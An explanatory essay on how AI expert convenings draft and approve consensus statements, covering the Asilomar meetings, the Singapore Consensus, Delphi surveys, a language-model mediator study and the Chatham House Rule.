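# How AI convenings draft consensus statements: surveys, confidentiality, approval thresholds and signatures

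## What it means for a group of experts to agree on a text

A consensus statement is a text that a group presents as its members' shared view. Two well-known examples about artificial intelligence came about quite differently. At a conference in Asilomar, California, participants voted on a list of draft principles, and 23 of these each won at least 90 per cent support, according to the organisers' account, the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). In 2023 several hundred researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence about the risk of extinction from AI.

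"Experts agreed" is a fair description of both Asilomar and the one-sentence 2023 statement, but the experts did different things. Asilomar participants could back one principle and reject another, whereas people who read the 2023 statement could only sign it or not, and the list of signatories doesn't show who chose not to.

A convening is an organised meeting or exchange whose participants are asked to produce or support a common text. Such texts come in five main kinds. A voted list contains the items that enough participants approved in separate votes on each item. A joint statement is a text that the participants of a meeting issue in the name of them all. A negotiated declaration is a text that delegates, usually from governments, bargain over until none objects. A signature statement is a fixed text that individuals publicly endorse by name. A chaired report is a longer document for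 which one person or a small team controls the drafting and decides how to handle contributors' comments. These kinds can overlap. For example, the Future of Life Institute also collected signatures for the list that the Asilomar participants had voted on.

### Approving, not objecting, signing and co-writing

People who approve an item may agree with it strongly or only slightly. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They offered four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option, and told people to choose "weakly agree" even for a slight preference. Thirty per cent of respondents agreed that funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half within ten years, but that included only 7 per cent who chose "agree"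 rather than "weakly agree". A convening that counts only yes votes would record the 30 per cent and might never learn how many of those people agreed only weakly.

Not objecting to a text takes less agreement than approving it. Michael and colleagues also let respondents answer that they knew too little about the issue or that the question was ill-posed. Nobody would count those answers as approval. But under a unanimity rule where a text passes unless someone objects, a participant with the same doubts may keep quiet and let it pass. A participant who mildly dislikes a sentence may also keep quiet, thinking a veto would lose them too much goodwill.

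Signing a whole text is different from approving its parts. Suppose three people vote on three items, and each dislikes a different one. Every item gets two out of three votes, yet nobody likes the whole list. Some of the three might sign it anyway because they think the two good items are worth the bad one. A signature shows that the signer preferred having their name on the text to leaving it off, but not what they think of any particular line.

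Co-authors can change the words of a text, which makes their commitment look the firmest, but they also have a stake in there being a text at all. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty (2006) studied scientists who had to set the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. He describes how concerns about credibility and authority shaped how they weighed reaching consensus against accurately reporting the extent of their disagreement. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty writes that expert committees often agree, openly or tacitly, to withhold information when they "jointly accept" a position. He lists possible motives, including a paternalistic belief that the public is better off hearing one voice and a wish to protect the members' standing as experts. Members can accept a position as the committee's own while privately believing something else.

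### Words, content and reasons

People can agree on a wording while meaning different things by it. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) undefined, because any definition would have put some respondents off, and asked people to answer according to how they thought the community should use the term. Of those who took a side, 58 per cent agreed that understanding AGI should be a significant priority for the field, though they may not have had the same thing in mind. The researchers did the same with "understand" in their questions about language models. Many respondents complained that they wanted a definition, but only 3 to 5 per cent marked any of those questions as ill-posed. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) notes a similar gap in a Pew survey of how the American public and experts view AI, which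 did not ask respondents how they define or use the term.

People who agree with what a sentence literally says may still disagree about what it implies. The Asilomar principle "Capability Caution" advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities, given the lack of consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that of course he agreed, since as a scientist he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, a worry he considered a distraction from job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, commenting on the same principle, concluded that researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for it.

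Agreement on reasons is rarer still, and a group can often do without it. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) used the title phrase for cases where people agree on a conclusion but not on the reasons for it. He argued that participants in a legal dispute can agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it while disagreeing about fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) adds the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstract formula such as "freedom of speech" and leave its applications open, which helps them write a constitution.

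*Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers work together through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they support the same policy for different reasons. Both groups might support norms of caution about publishing research that others could misuse, some because they fear disinformation and crime, others because they fear the open development of much more advanced systems. The paper recommends such agreements when the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical need is urgent, but it also describes their drawbacks. Supporters may not know in which future cases their alliance will break down, and settling early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer another.

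The most pointed warning in *Bridging the Gap* is that broad wording may produce only an apparent agreement. A certification scheme with named safety tests is an agreement on a policy, but a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development may be too broad to guide any action. The paper calls this outcome the worst of both worlds, since the parties have stopped arguing about principles without agreeing on a policy. That seems right, and it means that Sunstein's idea doesn't justify broad wording in general, because the 1995 version depends on the parties having something particular in common.

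Even when experts firmly agree on a conclusion, a record that omits their reasons loses information. In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that reporting only what a majority of scientists thinks can obscure their justifications and lines of evidence, which may conflict. If half the majority relies on evidence that is later discredited, a reader who saw only the conclusion cannot tell how much support remains.

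### Four things that people call vagueness

Critics of consensus texts often call them vague. The complaint can mean at least four things, and each has a different remedy.

In the sentence "Nobody should release a highly capable model without outside testing," the term "highly capable" is vague. Some models clearly are highly capable, some clearly are not, and no investigation would settle the cases in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, philosophers standardly define a vague term as one that has such borderline cases. People disagree with each other about these cases and also contradict themselves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research in which people gave inconsistent answers about whether an elevator is a vehicle.

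An enthusiast and an opponent could both vote for the sentence "Governments should sanction the use of face recognition by police", because "sanction" can mean permit or penalise. A speaker can resolve this ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not work for a term with borderline cases. Nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A drafting group can adopt a numerical cut-off for "highly capable", but the cut-off is a new proposal, and some supporters of the old wording may reject it.

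"Every developer should test its AI systems before release" is a general claim that covers both a chatbot with millions of users and a student's spam filter. Generality differs from vagueness ("prime number" is a general term with no borderline cases), but a general claim can still lose support. A participant who had only large chatbots in mind may withdraw support on noticing that the claim also covers the spam filter. Drafters can address this by listing exceptions or narrowing the class of systems.

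A claim can be weak and still precise. Claim B is weaker than claim A if B follows from A but A does not follow from B. "The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is greater than one in a billion" is therefore weaker than the same sentence with "one in ten", but its threshold is equally sharp. A person who puts the risk at 50 per cent and a person who puts it at one in a million can both support the weaker sentence while fully understanding what it means.

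Clarifying a weak claim doesn't make it more informative, because the claim is already clear. A group that wants a more informative text has to replace the weak claim with a stronger one, and will usually lose some support by doing so. Everyone who accepts the stronger claim should, if consistent, also accept the weaker one, so weakening a draft can only keep or add supporters. According to the encyclopedia, more specific claims are also less likely to be true.

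### Common knowledge and mistaken beliefs about the majority

Readers of a consensus statement may learn something about each other even if they learn nothing new about AI. Philosophers distinguish mutual knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, from common knowledge, where everyone also knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has learned that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge.

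The extra layers can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, diners at a picnic can see sauce on other people's faces but not on their own. Two of them are messy. The cook announces that at least one person has a messy face, which everybody can already see, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped her face. At the first ring neither messy diner moves, because each thinks the other may be the only one. But a lone messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once, so at the second ring both realize that they are messy. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement.

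The Center for AI Safety wrote that its statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take severe AI risks seriously. This aim makes sense if people in a field misjudge one another's views. Psychologists have found that groups often do, and call this pluralistic ignorance. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts an early study by Daniel Katz, who found that most white members of American college fraternities privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them. They wrongly believed that only a minority of members shared their view.

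Michael and colleagues found errors of the same kind when they asked NLP researchers to predict each other's answers. Eighty-two per cent wanted the field to give more priority to insights from neighbouring disciplines, but the average prediction was 53 per cent. The largest error was an overestimate. Respondents expected 47 per cent to believe that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, and 17 per cent did. The sample was small, at 327 people or about 5 per cent of the researchers the survey aimed at, and it leaned towards academics and Twitter users. That may explain part of the gap between predictions and answers, though even among industry respondents, 68 per cent wanted more priority for neighbouring disciplines, which is still above the prediction. Respondents did know quite well that their colleagues were divided on AGI.

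Meetings can produce pluralistic ignorance as well as cure it. The 2023 review describes students who are lost in a lecture, see no hands go up, and conclude that everyone else understands. A chair who asks whether anyone objects to a draft risks the same mistake, because each doubter takes the others' silence for support. A published list of signatures avoids that problem and makes it common knowledge who endorsed which words, though it doesn't show what each signer meant by them.

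### The exclusion test and the follow-up test

Two tests help show how much a text has settled. The exclusion test is whether the text rules out any view or action that a serious party to the debate defends. The follow-up test is whether the text's supporters give the same answer when asked what it implies in a particular case.

People with opposing views could all accept this invented sentence: "Developers of advanced AI should take appropriate measures against serious misuse." A campaigner for a halt to training larger models would consider a halt the appropriate measure, while a company satisfied with its existing filters would consider those enough. An advocate of publishing model weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a model, could accept it on the grounds that openness helps defenders find flaws. The sentence fails the exclusion test because it rules out only the view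 that developers should neglect even appropriate measures, which nobody defends.

The follow-up test is to ask the same three supporters whether a company may publish a model's weights in a specific case. Outside testers have found that the model gives useful help with breaking into hospital networks. The company's filters block most such requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters. The campaigner will presumably say no and the advocate of openness may well say yes, although both endorsed the sentence. The case has to specify these facts because otherwise two people who mean the same thing by "appropriate" could disagree only because one of them thinks the filters would keep working.

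The sentence could instead read, "No developer should publish the weights of a model before outside experts have tested it for help with cyberattacks." This version passes the exclusion test, because some advocates of openness reject any such precondition. Its supporters should also agree about a company that skips the tests. In the hospital case, however, the tests have taken place, so the new sentence doesn't settle the question and its supporters may divide again. A text can pass the follow-up test on one case and fail it on another, so the result depends heavily on who picks the cases.

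A sentence can also pass one test and fail the other. The sentence about sanctioning face recognition excludes a serious view whichever way it is read, but its supporters would disagree on the first follow-up question. A reader can apply the exclusion test with the text and some knowledge of the debate, while the follow-up test requires answers from the supporters.

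## How a draft is assembled: surveys, circulated texts and breakout groups

Participants in a convening usually vote on, sign or comment on a draft that someone else wrote. The drafters decide which topics it covers, how many separate claims it makes and how strong each claim is. Participants who join later can object to a line more easily than they can replace it. How much of the final text comes from the group therefore depends on when its members see the draft and how much they can change it.

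### The 2017 Asilomar list before the vote

According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference began by reviewing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology and tried to distil it into principles by looking for overlaps and possible simplifications. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additional principles, and they revised the list significantly in response. At the conference, small breakout groups worked through the revised list, adding several principles, improving others and in some cases producing competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and every principle on the final list was backed by at least 90 per cent of them.

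Looking for overlaps between reports favours agreement from the start. Suppose one report recommends that companies retrain the workers they replace, and another recommends that governments tax AI profits. An organiser could merge the two into "The gains from AI should reach everyone". Supporters of either proposal would accept that sentence, but it includes neither one. Participants who see only the merged sentence may never learn that anyone proposed something stronger.

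Some attendees thought merging was the most useful thing the organisers did. In *Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn (2017) asked Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, why he had signed. Lin answered that Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE had already published principles, and that the Institute had produced "something like a meta-analysis" of such proposals instead of duplicating that work. That is a fair reason to support the project, but "meta-analysis" is too generous a description. A good medical meta-analysis lists the studies it includes and explains how it combines them, so that others can repeat the work. The Institute says only that it looked for overlap and ways to simplify.

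The breakout groups were also asked to look for agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they met to discuss "what basic principles we could all agree on". People given that task look for wording that nobody objects to. If the organisers had asked which principles mattered most, the groups might have spent more time on the contested ones.

In his Slate Star Codex post *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), Scott Alexander describes a lunch session at which attendees discussed the principles, could change the wording and decided which ones they supported. He thought most of them were "generic platitudes". A Harvard philosophy professor moderated his table, explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, encouraged debate and then led everyone to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Friends at other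 tables told him that some people rolled their eyes, others became very emotional and some tables nearly came to blows. Alexander was writing to amuse and heard much of this second-hand, but his account suggests that what a table reported back depended partly on its moderator.

The order of events also mattered, because the breakout groups edited principles about ethics and values before hearing the speakers invited to discuss those subjects. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists two-hour breakout sessions after lunch on 6 and 7 January, and the panels on law and on ethics on 8 January. Before the first breakout session, attendees had heard a morning of keynotes from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other well-known researchers.

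Competing wordings gave a contested idea more than one chance of approval. If 70 per cent of attendees support a strong wording and 93 per cent support a weaker one, only the weaker one enters the list. Readers cannot tell from the list that the stronger one failed.

### What a survey before the meeting gains and what it leaves to the organisers

Attendees who answer a questionnaire before the meeting have not yet heard the keynotes or their senior colleagues' opinions, so their answers are closer to independent evidence. The questionnaire also gives quiet people as much weight as talkative ones.

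People's answers easily lose their independence when they see each other's. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers, and let some of them see other people's estimates before answering again. The estimates moved closer together without the group as a whole becoming more accurate, and the students grew more confident. An organiser who surveyed them only at the end would have had no way to tell that their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy.

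A questionnaire sent in advance can still influence respondents' answers. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked some voters to name the issue that had mattered most to their vote and read others a list of five issues to choose from. Thirty-five per cent of the first group named the economy, against 58 per cent of those who heard the list. Only 8 per cent of those who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43 per cent of the first group. The Asilomar organisers collected suggestions for new principles, but a busy researcher who receives a list of finished principles with room for additions will probably keep mostly to the list, as the voters who heard one did.

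The organisers also decide how to use the replies. If twelve people suggest twelve different restrictions on military AI, the organisers must choose whether to add twelve items, one broad item or none. The Institute reports that it incorporated the responses into the revised list, but it doesn't explain how it handled conflicting suggestions.

A first survey would be more useful if organisers published its results and repeated its questions after the discussion, so that readers could see which opinions had changed. At Asilomar the wording changed between the surveys, which makes the results difficult to compare even for someone who has both sets. Suppose support for a principle rose from 75 to 92 per cent after a breakout group rewrote it. The discussion may have persuaded the doubters, or the group may have deleted the phrase they objected to.

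### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, developed the Delphi method, a more disciplined way of questioning the same experts repeatedly. A facilitator selects a panel and sends every member the same questions. The members answer separately, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer. The facilitator then summarises the answers, typically by giving the median and the range containing the middle half, and asks members whose answers fall outside that range to explain why. Every member receives the summary and explanations and may change their answer. The facilitator repeats the cycle until a stopping rule applies.

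*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts took the point of view of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, they ranged from 167 to 360. The trial shows that the method can bring estimates together, but it doesn't show that the later estimates were more accurate, because nobody could check the answer.

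The stopping rule affects what the facilitator can claim. Some facilitators fix the number of rounds in advance, some stop when the answers settle, and others stop when a chosen share of the panel agrees. If a panel splits 60 to 40 in two successive rounds, a facilitator who stops when answers settle will report a stable disagreement. One who is waiting for 75 per cent agreement will send out another questionnaire, reminding the 40 per cent that they are in the minority. Some of them may then give in or stop replying.

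### Whether later rounds improve judgement

Reviewers have disagreed about how accurate the Delphi method is. Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of combining judgements. He concluded that panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform, which members feel through the statistical summary even though they never meet. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, were more favourable. They counted twelve studies in which Delphi groups did better than the plain average of separate answers, two in which they did worse and two ties. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

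Both reviews can be partly right, because conformity helps when the people who change their answers know less than the others, but does harm when the majority is wrong or the summary misleads. Cyphert and Gant (1971) tested the effect of a misleading summary in a Delphi study about a school of education. They told respondents that a poorly rated item had scored well, and in the next round the respondents rated it well above average. An honest facilitator would not do this, but the result shows that a summary can strongly influence ratings.

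Sharing reasons between survey rounds seems to improve the revisions people make. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), one group of forecasters received other people's reasons between rounds, a second received only the median forecast, and a third received nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. A convening that wants later rounds to improve the text should therefore circulate the arguments behind objections, not just the percentage who objected.

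The Delphi findings apply best to the factual parts of a consensus text, such as estimates of risk, because these experiments mostly concern questions with a correct answer that researchers can look up or wait for. A principle about how to share the benefits of AI has no such answer, so nobody can score a second draft of it for accuracy. For the non-factual parts, the main lesson is that people will move towards a reported majority whether or not they have heard a good argument for it.

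### The Singapore Consensus: a draft sent round for comment

When organisers circulate a draft for comment, they revise the text, and people may keep their opinions. This differs from a Delphi study, in which people revise their answers to a fixed question.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a guide to technical research on making AI safe, began as a consultation draft by an eight-member planning committee. The committee included Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, and on existing research agendas from AI companies, academics and government bodies. The committee sent the draft to all participants, and more than 100 people from 11 countries then attended a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025. After several rounds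 of written and in-person comments, the writers published a text "designed to synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

The description of the process mentions no vote and no step at which participants approved individual priorities. The document lists participants as contributors and notes that they express views in an individual capacity. "Contributor" is an accurate label for people who gave feedback, but the list doesn't distinguish someone who commented on one paragraph from someone who read every line and agreed with all of it.

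Descriptions for outside readers made stronger claims of agreement. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a short notice that appeared twelve days after the meeting, says the participants came together to "identify and demonstrate consensus". *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the policy website OECD.AI, presents the text as the shared priorities of over 100 experts. The published procedure doesn't show that the experts shared these priorities, though they may well have, since few people who travel to a conference on AI safety will object to research on testing, monitoring and secure design.

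The writers also tried to be inclusive about terminology and topics. They included a glossary but stressed that it only recorded how they used each term, and that they did not claim their definitions were better than the alternatives. This was sensible, because participants who define "alignment" differently could otherwise have spent the whole day debating it. Being inclusive about topics, however, can hide disagreement. A researcher who thinks a popular line of work is a dead end has little reason to oppose including it as long as their own favourite is there too. The disagreement comes out later, when a funder with a limited budget asks which projects to drop.

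A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). All eight members of the earlier committee returned, and six people joined, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers. As in 2025, the draft went to the committee and all participants for several rounds of comments. This time the participants came from 13 countries.

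An update has the advantage that people have already accepted most of its text. Anything in the 2025 text would presumably stay unless someone argued for removing it. The writers still made some large changes. They promoted "societal resilience", meaning preparation for failures and misuse that aren't prevented, from a subsection to one of four main areas. They also added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

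The 2026 text also contains forecasts, including that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. A participant could agree that biological misuse deserves research but reject this timescale. The executive summary describes a high level of expert agreement on research priorities but gives no figures. The organisers could have obtained figures with little effort by asking every participant to rate each priority and forecast anonymously once the final draft was ready.

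### The 1975 Asilomar statement: a draft written overnight

The 2017 conference took its setting and some of its prestige from a 1975 meeting at Asilomar. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met there for four days that February with a handful of lawyers and journalists. They discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, and the conditions for ending a voluntary moratorium on such research.

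Working groups had prepared reports in advance on different classes of experiment. The organising committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, stayed up on the last night to draft the statement. On the last morning the participants received copies, argued over the contents and voted by show of hands. Only a few opposed it. Berg and his colleagues revised the text again after the meeting and submitted it to the National Academy of Sciences.

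Because the committee drafted overnight, it could respond to three days of argument, including a session the evening before at which lawyers had warned the scientists about their liability for accidents. But participants then had only a morning to read and amend a technical document, and if they did not approve it, they would go home with the moratorium unresolved.

The political scientists Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out why this gives drafters power. On a scale of strictness from 0, where every experiment is allowed, to 10, where all experiments stop, a biologist might want a 4 but expect the rules to end up at 9 without a statement. That outcome is five points from what she wants, so she will vote for any draft that is closer, from 0 up to 8. If most participants resemble her, a cautious committee can obtain approval for an 8 and a relaxed one for a 1. A large majority would support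 either text, though neither matches what they would have chosen. The power to amend reduces the committee's freedom, and the scientists at Asilomar used it, but they had little time.

The organisers had made an even larger choice before anyone arrived, which was to focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. According to Blue and Hogan, Berg later attributed the meeting's success to this focus. They object that this is how the Asilomar model excludes wider questions and non-experts from the debate. A narrow agenda does make agreement easier. At a meeting 25 years later, many of the original organisers and a more varied group of guests concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because opinions had become too polarised and commercial interests too strong.

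### Group statements written by a language model

A human drafter who wants agreement tries to guess which wording each member will accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automates this guessing. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. One language model writes many candidate statements from the members' opinions, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then treats the predicted rankings as votes and selects a winner, using a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

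The researchers tested the system on 5,734 British residents. They recruited most of them through an online platform and a smaller, demographically representative sample for a virtual citizens' assembly. Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. They then rated and ranked several group statements, wrote a critique of the winning one, and rated and ranked revised versions that took the critiques into account. Finally, they chose between the winning original statement and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

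To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly appointed one member of each as a mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Group members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in how fairly the two sets summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's. The machine's lead was modest, and the mediators were amateurs with brief training, not experienced diplomats or conference chairs.

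Revising the statements in response to critiques had more effect, with participants in three further sets of groups preferring the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they liked it only because they had worked for it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not been given them. Participants ranked the statements higher when the machine had used the critiques. This is good evidence for comment rounds like the Singapore organisers', at least as a way of producing a text that people like better.

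The text may also shift towards the people who complain. In a follow-up discussion, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones tended to give the minority too much weight. A drafter working through comments could easily do the same, since satisfied participants have less to write about.

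### Changed views or a more acceptable text

Approval can rise without anyone changing their mind. The machine can search through dozens of wordings while opinions stay the same, and return the one it predicts people will like. The 2026 discussion attributes most of the strong endorsement to this predicted election, because it contributed more than the other parts of the system that the researchers tested by removing them. If selecting among wordings can raise approval this much among five strangers, a skilled drafting committee can presumably do something similar with a hundred experts without bringing their views any closer together.

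The researchers measured views separately by asking participants, before and after the discussions, how far they agreed with a fixed position such as "Taxes are too high". For each group they subtracted the smaller share from the larger, so a group in which 80 per cent agreed and 20 per cent disagreed scored 60 points, and an evenly split group scored zero. Scores rose in groups that used the machine, but not in groups whose members exchanged opinions without a mediator. Better wording can't explain the rise because the position stayed the same. The participants' reported views therefore did converge to some extent.

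It is less clear why they converged. Support for the majority position increased, which is consistent with both persuasion and conformity. When members of the minority read the group statement, they learn the majority's arguments, but also that most of the group holds that view. The researchers argue that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts, and that deliberation helped shared views to emerge. That would be more convincing if the shifts lasted, but the second survey came immediately after the discussions, too soon to tell. A survey some weeks later would help, as would an experiment in which some people read the same arguments without learning that they came from their own group.

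The experiments also involved members of the public with no professional stake in the wording. An AI researcher whose employer, rivals and funders will read the text has stronger reasons to bargain over it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe (2025) that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think consensus should be the aim of deliberation. The objection applies equally to a human chair who asks a breakout group what everyone can accept. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI in general. The study did not test the quality of what an AI mediator writes.

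*Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back for the next round. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A convening that did this could produce a draft with high predicted approval before any participant had read it, but the organisers would still have to ask the participants whether they agreed.

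## Confidentiality: the Chatham House Rule and secret ballots

Whether participants object to a draft they think is wrong depends partly on who will find out. An employee of an AI company may not want her managers to know that she favours legal limits on their work, and an academic may not want a funder to know that he finds the subject overblown. Organisers can reduce these risks by promising to keep certain things private. The best-known such promise is the Chatham House Rule.

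### What the Rule covers

Under the Rule, as stated by Chatham House, a London think tank that studies international affairs, participants "are free to use the information received", but they must reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)" or of anyone else at the meeting. Suppose a researcher says that her company skipped a safety test. Another participant may write that an AI company skipped a safety test, as long as nothing in the article identifies her. That can be hard to avoid, because if only one company at the meeting has the relevant kind of system, repeating the remark is enough to identify her.

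The Rule therefore protects people but lets participants share the information. Organisers who also want to protect the information need a stricter rule, such as "off the record", which Chatham House (2024) defines in a code of conduct for its members to mean that nobody may use the information for publication. Other versions of the Rule are also in circulation. The one in *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, also bars participants from disclosing that they learned the information at that meeting, which the current official wording does not do.

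According to the members' code, the Rule dates from 1927 and suits meetings where people might feel constrained by their ties to an employer, a government or a political party. But it only restricts what participants tell outsiders. Everyone in the room still hears who said what, so the Rule is little help to a junior researcher whose head of department is also there.

Enforcement is also weak. Chatham House can exclude its own members and guests for a breach, but it takes no responsibility for meetings that others host. It advises organisers to record in writing that the Rule applies, and to read it out in full or send it to everyone in advance, rather than assume that participants understand it.

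### Remarks, attendance and votes

Organisers can keep private who said what, who attended and how each person voted. A dissenter's risks depend on which of these the organisers keep private. For example, a company researcher might dislike a sentence that her employer and most people at the meeting support: "Developers should keep building more capable models while safety research catches up."

If the organisers protect only remarks, she can argue against the sentence without being named in the press. But the other participants still hear her, and one of them may later decide whether she gets a job or grant. If the organisers also publish a list of attendees beside the finished text, readers will probably assume she supports it. She can correct them only by making her objection public, which gives up the privacy the organisers promised her.

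Keeping attendance private removes that problem, and it helps people for whom attending is itself a risk, such as a scientist whose government distrusts the other participants. But outsiders then cannot assess the participants or ask any of them what happened.

In a secret ballot, nobody can connect a vote with the person who cast it. This protects a researcher from the people in the room as well as those outside. She can say nothing in the discussion and still vote no. The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 voted by show of hands, so the few opponents had to identify themselves in front of their colleagues. An online survey may not be secret if the organisers store names with the answers. No ballot can hide individual votes when the result is unanimous, because a total of 30 out of 30 reveals how all 30 people voted.

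When votes are secret, drafters learn how many people dislike a sentence but not why. They can ask for unsigned comments along with the votes, as facilitators do in Delphi studies.

### Which AI meetings used the Rule

The Future of Life Institute organised a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, two years before its Asilomar meeting. The organisers said they used "Chatham House Rules", but they described a different arrangement. According to the Institute's *AI conference* (2015), there were no media, and "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". The actual Rule lets participants share any statement without permission if they conceal who said it.

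The organisers used the label "Chatham House Rules" loosely. They were stricter than the Rule about content, but disclosed more about attendance than it allows. They published a list of participants with biographies, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes a group photograph that identifies Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and dozens of others. Most speakers posted their talks. The participants presumably agreed to all this. According to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the organisers did not make the conference public until it was over, so participants had some privacy beforehand.

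In her account of the 2017 Asilomar conference, Conn refers to a "FrieNDA" and does not mention the Chatham House Rule. The word is apparently a pun on "friend" and NDA, a non-disclosure agreement. She explains that because of it the organisers were posting videos and slides only with each speaker's approval, though they expected to post almost everything. Anyone can watch Musk, Hassabis and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discuss what might follow human-level AI, and the organisers named the people in the group photograph and sixteen others who had missed it.

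The published schedule has video links for the panels but none for the breakout sessions, so the public can see very little of the work that produced the conference's text. This is sensible if the aim is frank editing, but outsiders have to rely on the organisers and a few participants for accounts of what happened in the groups.

### Advice for meetings between rival countries

Confidentiality is more urgent when participants come from countries that distrust each other. *International AI safety dialogues*, by Guest, Aird and Heide, contains advice for organisers of unofficial meetings, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where technical experts from at least the United States and China discuss catastrophic risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published it in October 2023.

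Their firmest recommendation on confidentiality is that nobody should attribute remarks to speakers. People then talk more freely, and a good proposal doesn't become controversial because of who suggested it. They acknowledge that this may reduce accountability in harmful ways and think it could do more harm than good at meetings between governments. That distinction seems right, because a scientist who speaks for herself owes the public less explanation than an official who makes commitments for a country.

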